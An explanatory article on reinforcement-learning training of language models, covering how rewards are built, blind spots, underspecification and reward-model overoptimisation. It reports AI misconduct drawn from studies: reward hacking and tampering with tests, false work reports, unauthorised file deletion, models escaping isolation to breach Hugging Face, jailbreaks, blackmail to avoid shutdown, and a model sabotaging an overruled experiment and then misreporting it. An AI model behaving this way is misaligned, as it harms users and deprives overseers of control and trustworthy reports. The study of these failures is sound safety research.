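# Finding where AI models fail when they are trained by reward

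## What is reward-based training, and what counts as a failure?

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, given the text so far. Developers train it in several stages to become a chat assistant, or an agent that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a command line. Reward-based training, also known as reinforcement learning, is usually the last stage. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more probable. The model in training is called the policy when it is viewed as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. One complete attempt, with all its steps, is called a rollout.

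Someone has to choose what the reward measures, and that measure is nearly always narrower than what people want from the model. For example, a coding agent might receive a bug report and a copy of a software repository, edit the code, and earn a reward of 1 if the unit tests pass and 0 if they fail. A unit test is a small program that checks whether one part of the code works as intended. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 system card* (2025) describes a similar real agent, GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks to follow instructions, write in a human style and keep running tests until they passed. An agent of this kind can earn the full reward in a rollout that its user would still call a failure.

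### From predicting text to earning reward

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers adjust the model's internal parameters so that it better predicts the next word across a very large body of text, most of it from the web. This produces a base model, which does little except continue text. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), gives an example from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model completed it with George W. Bush's name and then continued with the governor of Florida, a senator and some calendar trivia, much as a web page might.

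The next stage is fine-tuning on examples. The model trains on the same prediction task, but the text now consists of requests with good answers. For the coding agent, the examples would be bug reports followed by competent repairs. The model learns the format of an assistant and some basic skills by imitation, but it gets no direct information about which answers are bad.

Reward-based training supplies that information. Fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce one given answer word by word, whereas reinforcement learning scores a whole response and also pushes the model away from low-scoring ones. The agent tries to fix the same bug several times, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that passed. In the standard setup that the RLHF Book describes, the entire response gets a single score, so a sensible edit and a careless deletion in the same passing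 attempt get the same credit.

Published recipes show how the balance between the stages has shifted. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used roughly 10,000 fine-tuning examples, then human comparisons of answers, then reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Tülu 3, an open recipe released in 2024 by the Allen Institute for AI, has about a million fine-tuning examples, about a million preference pairs and a short final stage of about 10,000 prompts with automatically checkable answers. DeepSeek alternated between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for its R1 model. It started with a set of worked reasoning samples, did a long reinforcement-learning run, fine-tuned again on about 800,000 samples, and finished with a run that mixed several kinds of reward. Reinforcement learning for R1 took about 5% as many processor hours as pretraining, and the RLHF Book reports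 that this share has grown a good deal since. The three-stage order simplifies a process with many rounds, and companies do not publish the full recipes of their leading models.

### Three sources of reward

The oldest source of reward in this line of work is a reward model. People, or another AI model, pick the better of two responses, and developers train a separate model on those choices to score new responses. For the coding agent, engineers would choose between two patches for the same bug. A reward model's score can reflect qualities that nobody knows how to write a check for, such as readability or tone, but it is an estimate of what the raters would have preferred.

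A verifiable reward comes from a mechanical check. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) says the check is usually a unit test or an exact match with a known answer, and notes that the method requires a ground truth to check against. The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, explains in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) how it produces such checks in bulk. Its pipeline takes a bug fix that programmers have merged into a public project, separates the repair from the tests that came with it, and restores the code to its broken state. The tests must fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one. The agent then gets the broken version and a description of the problem.

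The third source is a grader that follows written criteria, called a rubric. The rubric splits quality into explicit points, a language model assesses each point, and a formula combines the results into one number (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026). Rubrics are meant to extend reinforcement learning "beyond verifiable domains", as the subtitle of *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) puts it. The Qwen Team's rubrics for web pages average about 26 items per task, and more than a third of the items concern whether the page works. A rubric for the coding agent could include whether the patch leaves unrelated files alone and whether the closing message is accurate, but the reward would depend on how well the grader judges these points.

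Developers often combine these sources. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites work in which combining checkable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open ones worked better than using either alone. Combining them helps because they have different weaknesses. *The Verification Horizon* compares checks by their cost at scale, how much of the user's intent they cover, and how well they resist exploitation by a model trained to score highly on them. Unit tests are cheap and fairly hard to exploit but cover little of that intent. Language-model graders cover more but are easier to exploit. Expert human review covers intent well and is hard to exploit, but it is too expensive for millions of rollouts.

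### The objective and the penalty for drift

Whatever the source of the reward, the standard objective has the same shape:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big) \Big]$$

Here x is a task from the training set D, and y is the model's output. The policy is π, and π(·|x) is the probabilities it assigns to all possible outputs for that task. The reward is r(x, y), which for the coding agent is 1 or 0. 𝔼 means an average, so the first term is the average reward over tasks and attempts.

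The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The drift is measured by D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for an output to the starting model's, averaged over the outputs the policy produces. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to outputs that were improbable under the starting model. The developer sets the penalty's weight, β, and a smaller β lets the policy move further from the starting model to increase its reward. The penalty is included because the starting model already has broad abilities, while the reward is only a stand-in for what people want.

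The penalty does not correct for a reward that leaves something out. For a fixed reward, the policy that maximises the objective multiplies the starting probability of each output by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the starting model fixes the bug cleanly in 20% of attempts, fixes it but deletes an unrelated file in 1%, and fails in 79%. Both kinds of fix earn a reward of 1, so with β at 0.2 their probabilities are multiplied by e^5, about 148. After rescaling, 92.9% of attempts are clean fixes, 4.6% are fixes with a deletion and 2.5% fail to fix the bug. The ratio of clean to destructive fixes is still 20 to 1, but deletions have risen from 1% to 4.6% of attempts because both kinds of fix have become more common. Real training runs only approximate this optimum and may shift the ratio either way.

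### What a passing score leaves out

The coding agent's score records whether the tests passed on the repository as the agent left it. An incorrect solution may pass (a false positive) and a correct one may fail (a false negative), for instance when the tests check something other than what the bug report asked for. The bigger problem is that the score leaves out everything the tests don't check, including other files, the steps the agent took and its message to the user.

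A task in *VeriHarm-Bench* by Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) shows that a failure can look ordinary. The user asks for a script that appends the contents of one file to another and does not append them again if it is run twice. The agent merges the text correctly but then empties the source file, which leaves nothing to append on a second run. The task's test passes, but the user has lost the contents of a file they had not asked the agent to change.

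A reward that consists of unit tests also does not penalize false reports to the user. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a conversation in which a developer complained of missing database tables. The agent added some set-up code and said that the tables would now exist, but the code discarded every instruction to create them. The developer found out after restarting the server and getting the same errors.

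The agent may also interfere with the test. When the Qwen Team reviewed rollouts of one of its models, it found tampering with the tests in 3.69% and tampering with the surrounding evaluation code in 8.25%. The team had already hardened the environment, and these rollouts passed less often than average. Still, 47% of those that tampered with the tests and 41% of those that tampered with the evaluation code counted as solved, and a pass alone doesn't show how the agent obtained it.

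Developers can extend the reward to cover a behaviour it left out, but only once someone has noticed that behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's own edits. OpenAI therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits during training and rewarded the model for leaving them in place.

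### Five kinds of failure

*Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs*, a post from the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, defines a misalignment failure mode as a systematic discrepancy between the intended training objective and the model's behaviour in use. It groups these discrepancies by whether they arise between one setting and another, between the objective and what the model learned, or between the model's internal reasoning and its output. This grouping is by cause, and causes are hard to establish, so someone who has to find and count failures does better to start with what a reader can observe in the rollout. Most of these failures fall into five observable kinds.

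The most obvious failure is a wrong answer, such as a patch that leaves the bug in place or breaks something else. Tests catch many of these failures but not all. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests for single features and hidden tests for the same features in combination. A database might pass separate tests for joining tables and for grouping rows, then fail on a query that does both.

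Unsafe content is text or code that the developer's policy forbids, such as working malware. Unit tests do not detect it, so developers measure it separately. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI reports the share of responses that follow its policies in deliberately difficult conversations, and warns that the error rates do not represent those in average traffic.

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend, such as by rewriting a test. Researchers draw the line between hacking and ordinary wrong answers differently. *The Verification Horizon* defines hacking as a false positive in which the agent actively exploits a leak or loophole rather than merely benefiting from a gap in the tests. Zhao and colleagues apply the term to the whole difference between visible and hidden test scores. Some of that difference is hacking by any definition, as when one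 agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a lookup table of the test inputs. But some of it comes from features that were built honestly and do not work together. Weaker models also show larger differences, which suggests that the cause is at least partly a lack of skill.

Misleading reports are false or unsupported statements by a model about its own work. Yang and colleagues examined 339 such claims that agents had conceded after a user challenged them, and 69.3% overstated the success of the task. The rest misreported observations, cited irrelevant evidence, or gave faulty technical explanations, and some claims fell into more than one category. A misleading report is not always a reward hack. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, counts fetching the official bug fix from the internet as reward hacking, but logs unverified claims that tests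 passed without counting them.

Unauthorised actions go beyond what the user or operator permitted, and most are mundane. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 207 incidents and exploits involving files, of which 44% concerned overwriting, 39% deletion and 17% leaked secrets. In 42% of all cases, harm occurred outside the project the agent was working on. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an extreme case. During internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI models running under reduced safeguards got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

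One rollout can show several kinds of failure at once. An agent that edits a test and then tells the user the bug is fixed has both hacked the reward and misreported its work, and a count should include both. The classification does not depend on motive. In July 2026, developers complained that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) recorded deletion without authorisation, while the head of OpenAI's Codex team described "an honest mistake" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The deletion fits the category of unauthorised action under either description.

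### Which failures, how often, and from what point

A failure mode, unlike a mishap, is a recurring kind of unwanted behaviour with a describable trigger. In that episode, according to OpenAI, the user had most often granted full access without protective isolation, and the model tried to redefine the variable that names the home directory to make a temporary folder, but deleted the home directory by mistake. Anyone with that description can try to reproduce the failure.

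A few reproducible cases are enough to show that a failure mode exists, so it makes sense to search deliberately for situations that make a model fail, as red-teaming does. Chen and colleagues had a model reword harmless coding tasks, up to five times each, until an agent both passed the task's test and caused a specified kind of damage. They kept the best 150 of the 1,046 resulting cases. On these, frontier agents not used in the search completed 95.1% of tasks, but only 37.0% without causing the damage. The result shows that the behaviour exists and carries over to stronger models, but it can't be used to estimate how often the behaviour occurs in everyday use, because the tasks were selected for having caused harm.

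To measure how often a model fails, we need a failure rate, which is the number of rollouts that a human or model judge counts as failures, divided by all rollouts in a sample from a stated population of tasks. Yang and colleagues come close to this for misleading reports. They randomly sampled sessions from real conversations between developers and agents, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of 435 work reports (37.24%). Constructed tests can give very different results. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents given a list of files to review left at least one entirely unread in 67.9% of runs, and 59% to 96% of incomplete runs, depending on the model, ended in a misleading report.

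The choice of task population can affect the failure rate more than the choice of model. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 (2025) inside the agent framework smolagents. The model deleted files without being asked in 24% of the file-management tasks and in none of the code-writing tasks. Rates for different failure modes can also move in opposite directions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, found that failures per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while violations of developers' explicit constraints and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the remaining failures.

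The breakdown point is the lowest level of some stress, such as task length, at which the failure rate crosses a limit set in advance. *SpecBench* uses program size as the stress, from about 1,500 lines to about 110,000. Zhao and colleagues report a worst-case drop from visible to hidden tests of 21 percentage points on tasks below 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000. A team that counts any drop of more than 25 points as a failure would therefore find no failures below 10,000 lines, so its breakdown point would be somewhere above that. A team that tolerates only 10 points might well find that the same agents break down at a much smaller size. Program size is also a rough measure of stress. It accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the study's fitted trend, and some short tasks were hard for reasons unrelated to length.

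## Does rewarding defined correct behaviour leave blind spots?

A blind spot is a failure mode that neither the reward nor the developer's existing tests detect. A reward that accepts wrong behaviour can easily create one, as the next section discusses. But blind spots can remain even when every rollout gets the score developers would have wanted. Training scores the model only in the situations it encounters, rare failures barely change the average score, and under some popular training methods the model learns nothing from a set of attempts that all score the same. It is harder to tell how much this matters in practice, because reward-based training also penalises failures that nobody named in advance, and good behaviour learned in one setting sometimes carries over to another.

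### Situations that training never visits

Training maximises average reward over the training tasks, so two policies that behave alike on those tasks get the same score even if they behave differently on others. A policy's behaviour on an unfamiliar task is a by-product of what it learned in training, because the same parameters produce its behaviour on every task.

Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. To see how much such models differ on other data, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting values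 of the parameters. The copies labelled about 75.9% of ordinary test images correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's score on ordinary images did little to predict its score on the corrupted ones.

Language models behaved in much the same way. The team trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. But they differed widely in how closely their associations between gender and occupation matched US employment statistics, with correlations from 0.3 to 0.7.

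The most important result is how much the copies differed. If the training data had actively favoured a bad shortcut, every copy should have learned it. Since they differed, the data must have been compatible with more than one solution, and the random seed determined which one each copy learned. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result describes one trained model, not the method that produced it, so a developer who retrains a model can't assume that the old result still holds. These models all learned from labelled examples instead of reward, and the figures don't measure the behaviour of language-model agents. The argument still applies to those agents, because any objective that covers only the training tasks can't distinguish between policies that behave the same way on those tasks.

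Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed the problem in agents that did learn from reward. In the simple video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to dodge enemies and obstacles. It earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. The reward was correct throughout, but on every training level running to the end earned the same as collecting the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn.

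This is called goal misgeneralisation. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue something other than what training rewarded. The definition concerns apparent behaviour, so it requires no claim about what the agent wants. It excludes an agent that blunders into enemies on unfamiliar levels, because that is a failure of capability. Goal misgeneralisation also differs from gaming the evaluation, and ICLR Blogposts traces it instead to ambiguity in the training environment.

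Test figures can make such a failure look like a partial success. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels of the same game and found that it still got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but the study's baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Coins often lie on or near the way to the end, so an agent that ignores them will pick some up by accident. *CoinRun* suggests that even the 3.63-point gap may only reflect better avoidance of monsters and lava.

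The failure was easy to fix once researchers knew what to vary. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did far better when just 2% of its training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the original failure and eliminated it by placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training. The agent then found coins everywhere. The problem was harder to fix in a maze game, where the agent had learned to head for the top right corner because the cheese was always there during training. It kept using location as a guide until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large region.

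But the CoinRun levels were already varied, since the game generates a new layout each time, and the coin was still always at the end of the level in training. A developer has to know, or guess, which features always occur together in training but may appear separately later. Sometimes training doesn't even imply a right answer. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, going by colour instead of shape, though its training had favoured neither.

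Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, made a similar argument about chat models. Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training, in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The model therefore has abilities in areas where it never practised refusing. If this is right, models should often answer harmful requests written in an unusual form that they can still read, and OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 often did. Attacks that exploited this gap, or a conflict between following instructions and refusing, succeeded on over 96% of the harmful requests in the study. They succeeded on all 32 requests from the developers' own red-teaming, which safety training had specifically addressed.

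Those percentages describe models from 2023, but the same kind of gap turned up again two years later. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. The team mostly attributes the blackmail to safety training that had not covered such situations, rather than to training that encouraged it directly or to a side effect of training on other skills. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of chat conversations without tools, whereas the blackmail occurred when the model acted as an agent with tools. The team hypothesises that in situations safety training covers poorly, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about AIs that misbehave.

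### Rare failures and the average reward

Even in situations that come up in training, a failure can be too rare to have much effect. Suppose a coding agent does something seriously wrong in 1 of every 10,000 rollouts, and the reward correctly gives those rollouts a 0 instead of the 1 they would otherwise have earned. The average reward drops by 0.0001. If the agent passes about 80% of its tasks, chance alone moves the average for a batch of 1,024 rollouts up or down by about 0.0125, or 125 times as much. A developer would have to average the rewards of 16 million rollouts to make the chance variation as small as the drop.

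Most batches contain no example of the failure at all. The chance that a batch of 1,024 rollouts contains at least one is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{1024}\approx 0.097,$$

or about 10%. From the other 90% of batches, the policy gets no direct information about the failure.

Averaged over many batches, the training signal against the failure is correspondingly weak. Suppose a policy chooses once between a good action, which earns 1, and a bad action, which earns 0, and takes the bad one with probability p. The basic training rule, the policy gradient, lowers the log-odds of the bad action, log(p/(1−p)), by an amount proportional to p(1−p). That product is 0.25 when the policy takes the bad action half the time, and about 0.0001, or 2,500 times smaller, when it does so once in 10,000 attempts. Training therefore removes rare failures more slowly than common ones.

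Some failures do more harm than others, which weakens the case for that order of work. A 0-to-1 reward gives 0 both to a patch that doesn't work and to a rollout that wipes the user's home directory. A developer could score the wiped directory at −100, which would make training push against it about a hundred times as hard, but only if they had already thought of that failure. The volume of use also matters, because an agent that completes a million rollouts a day would produce this 1-in-10,000 failure about 100 times a day.

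An overall rate of 1 in 10,000 can also mean that the failure is common for some people. Suppose 1% of an agent's tasks involve moving a database, and the agent destroys data in 1% of those. A user who only moves databases will see the failure about once in every hundred tasks. D'Amour and colleagues looked for uneven performance in ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions from photographs. The copies' accuracy varied more on some skin types than it did overall. Chance could explain most of those differences, but probably not the one for a skin type that made up about 20% of the test images (p = 0.03). The team treats this result as exploratory.

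### Groups of rollouts that all score the same

The way a training method compares rollouts can create a further gap. A score of 1 doesn't show whether a rollout was better than the policy usually manages, so most methods convert the score into an advantage, which is the score minus some baseline. Group-relative methods, such as the group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) that DeepSeek used for R1, take the baseline from the policy's other attempts at the same task. The policy attempts the task G times, and rollout i, with reward r_i, gets the advantage

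$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes the rollout more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. If all G rollouts have the same reward, each r_i equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and so is every advantage. (The standard deviation is zero as well, and programmers add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The method learns nothing from the group's rewards, and this is true whether every attempt passed or every attempt failed.

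Uniform groups become more common as the policy improves. If the policy passes a task with probability q and the attempts are independent, all G attempts in a group score the same with probability q^G + (1−q)^G. For groups of eight, this probability is under 1% at a pass rate of 50%, 43% at 90%, and 92% at 99%. If the policy fails a task only once in 10,000 attempts, 99.9% of groups contain no failure, and the policy learns nothing from them.

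The same thing happens on tasks that are too hard. If a policy never solves a task, every attempt in a group scores zero. One attempt may have stopped and admitted it couldn't solve the task while another deleted half the repository, but a pass-or-fail reward doesn't train the policy to favour the first.

Behaviour on such tasks can still change, because training on other groups in the batch changes the same parameters, as does the penalty for drift where developers use one. Neither effect depends on how well the policy did on the task. The problem is also specific to this family of methods. Some other methods train a second model to predict the reward and compare each rollout with the prediction, so eight passes still provide a training signal if the prediction was below 1.

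### How a GPT-4o update passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company didn't catch this before release.

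OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to do with memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

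Before launch, offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which OpenAI gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but some were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Given the good results, the company went ahead despite the experts' vague unease. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

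The case only partly fits the assumption of a correct reward, since the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data sometimes rewarded the wrong answers. It is a blind spot because the tests shared this weakness. The A/B tests included the same kind of feedback as one of their measures, so one check on the new reward measured nearly the same thing as the reward. A model that had become too agreeable would probably do well on both.

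Sycophancy was also a known risk. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged it, OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But the company had no sycophancy test that could have stopped the launch. Afterwards it began adding such tests and committed to letting concerns about behaviour block a release, even when A/B tests look good. This account is OpenAI's own, written within days, and includes no experiment separating the effects of the individual changes, so the causes are less certain than the absence of a test.

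### Penalties for failures that nobody named

Reward-based training can also fix failures that developers didn't think of. The policy produces its own attempts, so the failures that turn up in training are the ones it currently tends to make. A rollout that scores worse than the others becomes less likely, even if nobody has described what is wrong with it.

Training also has more chances to correct a rare failure over a whole run than in a single batch. A failure with a rate of 1 in 10,000 is missing from nine batches in ten, but it occurs about 1,000 times in 10 million rollouts. Group-relative methods give each occurrence a large weight. If seven rollouts in a group of eight earn 1 and the other earns 0, the failure gets an advantage of −2.65 and each success gets 0.38.

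Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, argue that penalising wrong answers is a powerful part of training. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) argues that examples of faulty reasoning help models on problems outside the domain they trained on. Both papers concern reasoning, where wrong answers are often easy to identify. It is less clear how far the benefit extends to behaviour such as an agent's treatment of a user's files.

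A penalty can even affect failures that the policy didn't sample. Suppose a simplified policy keeps one adjustable score for each possible output. It fixes a bug cleanly 60% of the time, writes a patch that doesn't work 30% of the time, fixes the bug but deletes a file 1% of the time, and does something else 9% of the time (these numbers are again invented). A small penalty on the broken patch raises the score of each other output in proportion to its current probability. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, the clean fix gains all the probability that the broken patch loses, and the deletion becomes slightly rarer even though the policy didn't sample it.

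This works because the policy already favours the clean fix. If the clean fix had a probability of 1% and the deletion 60%, the same penalty would make deletions more common, although the policy would soon sample a deletion and be penalised for that too. Real language models share parameters among outputs, so they may differ from this simple example in either direction.

So the defence works well for failures that occur often enough in visited situations for training to sample them, provided they earn a lower reward. It does much less for the agent that first meets a misplaced coin after training, because it then has to rely on good behaviour carrying over to new situations.

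### Whether good behaviour carries over

Developers can't list every situation that a model will meet, but they may not need to if the model learns general principles and applies them to new cases. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Kutasov and colleagues, the Anthropic team that diagnosed the gap in Claude 4's safety training. They tested remedies with honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, in this case by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

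Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data.

The team then tried training data that looked much less like the test. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. The AI has no tools and faces no dilemma of its own. Training on 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this data matched the best earlier result, which had taken about 85 million. The model also did better on a broader automated assessment of its behaviour.

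Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios close to the honeypots, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to get the newer kind of safety training. The two models also differed in other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence than this comparison.

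Most of the experiments used fine-tuning on examples, so they are only indirect evidence about reward-based training, although the team reports similar effects when it used the same prompts with rewards. One experiment tested reinforcement learning directly. The team took training tasks in which a user makes a harmful request in a chat, then added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions. The requests stayed the same and the tools were of no use for the tasks, but the model still improved faster on the honeypots, where it had to act as an agent. The difference was small but significant. It suggests that even superficial variety in training tasks can broaden what a model learns, much as a few misplaced coins did in CoinRun.

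Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, provide evidence for both sides. They trained two copies of a small Llama model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences in different ways, one by affordability and the other by American values. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations that expressed these preferences, such as liking cream cheese better than Brie. The copy trained on the affordability documents went on to prefer cheaper options in art and transport, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics. The same examples had produced two different sets of values, which clearly demonstrates underspecification in a language model. But the result also shows that developers can determine which values a model learns by teaching it the reasons behind the examples.

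The method also worked on a more serious problem. Li and colleagues tested models as company email agents that discover they may be replaced and could do harm to prevent it. Training on documents that explain the intended principles, then fine-tuning on simple conversations, cut the rate of harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, left rates of 48% and 14% respectively. With enough of these conversations, though, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents, so their advantage may shrink with more training.

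Explaining the rules also reduced one kind of failure more than adding rules did. After training on rules alone, Qwen2.5-32B misused its own safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. The rate fell to 12% when Li and colleagues added more detailed rules, and to 2% when they instead explained the values behind the original ones.

The main evidence against relying on carry-over comes from deliberate searches for exceptions. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new situations in which current models would misbehave as agents. In one, an agent at a fictional AI laboratory has objected to an experiment and its colleagues have overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run it replaced the data the experiment depended on with zeros, then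 reported that everything had gone normally.

Anthropic's newer models did better, but they didn't reliably accept the decision. All four had received the newer safety training, yet out of 20 runs each, Claude Opus 4.5 interfered without permission in 8, Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5. They told the team each time, which is consistent with honesty carrying over, but the training had not taught them when to leave a decision to other people. Lynch and colleagues caution against treating these numbers as a ranking, because they developed the scenario by testing it repeatedly on a few models, especially Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

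The two bodies of evidence are compatible. A model's failure rate on a fixed set of tests can fall to almost nothing while a deliberate search still finds new failures, because the search can try situations that the tests don't cover. The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues and by Li and colleagues show that carry-over occurs and that developers can strengthen it, but they don't establish how far it extends, and neither team tested it on every kind of failure. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out situations in which Claude would take harmful actions that their tests miss. They also don't claim that teaching principles would stop a model from learning to hack its reward in training environments that encourage it.

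## What happens when the reward accepts wrong behaviour?

When a reward gives a high score to something developers don't want, training makes that behaviour more common. The fault can look small at first, because a reward model that ranks most answers correctly may still be badly wrong about the few it scores highest, which are the ones training favours. Developers can search for such errors and repair some of them. It is harder to deal with what else a policy learns when it finds that a hack gets a high score. In some experiments, models that learned to hack their rewards also misbehaved in unrelated tasks, and in others a model's honesty depended on what it had learned about its grader.

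### Why accuracy on familiar answers isn't enough

Developers normally test a reward model on unseen pairs of answers from the same source as its training pairs. A good result means that the model ranks typical answers well. Reinforcement learning then makes the policy's answers less and less typical, so the earlier result is weak evidence of how well the reward model ranks them.

Part of the trouble is noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a reward model whose score is an answer's true quality X plus an independent random error Z. If both are normally distributed with an average of zero, an answer with score s has an expected quality of

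$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \text{score}=s] = s\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

If answer quality and scoring error vary equally, an answer that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point better than average, because high scores partly reflect errors in the answer's favour. Higher-scoring answers are still better on average, so this kind of noise can't explain why answers eventually get worse.

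The decline probably comes from patterns that hold in the training data but fail outside it. Suppose that in every training pair the longer answer was the better one. The reward model may learn that length is always good, and a policy that trains against it will then write longer answers, even past the point where length helps. Gao and his co-authors had seen optimised policies do this in other experiments, even when people would have preferred a short answer.

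### How true reward rises and then falls

Measuring the decline in detail would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of humans and treated its scores as the true reward. They labelled pairs of answers with the gold model and used the labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against the small models and tracked the gold score.

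They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, so the policy itself never changes. The other method was reinforcement learning. For both, the team measured how far the optimised policy had moved from the starting one as d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The gold reward, counted from the starting policy's average, closely followed two simple curves:

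$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

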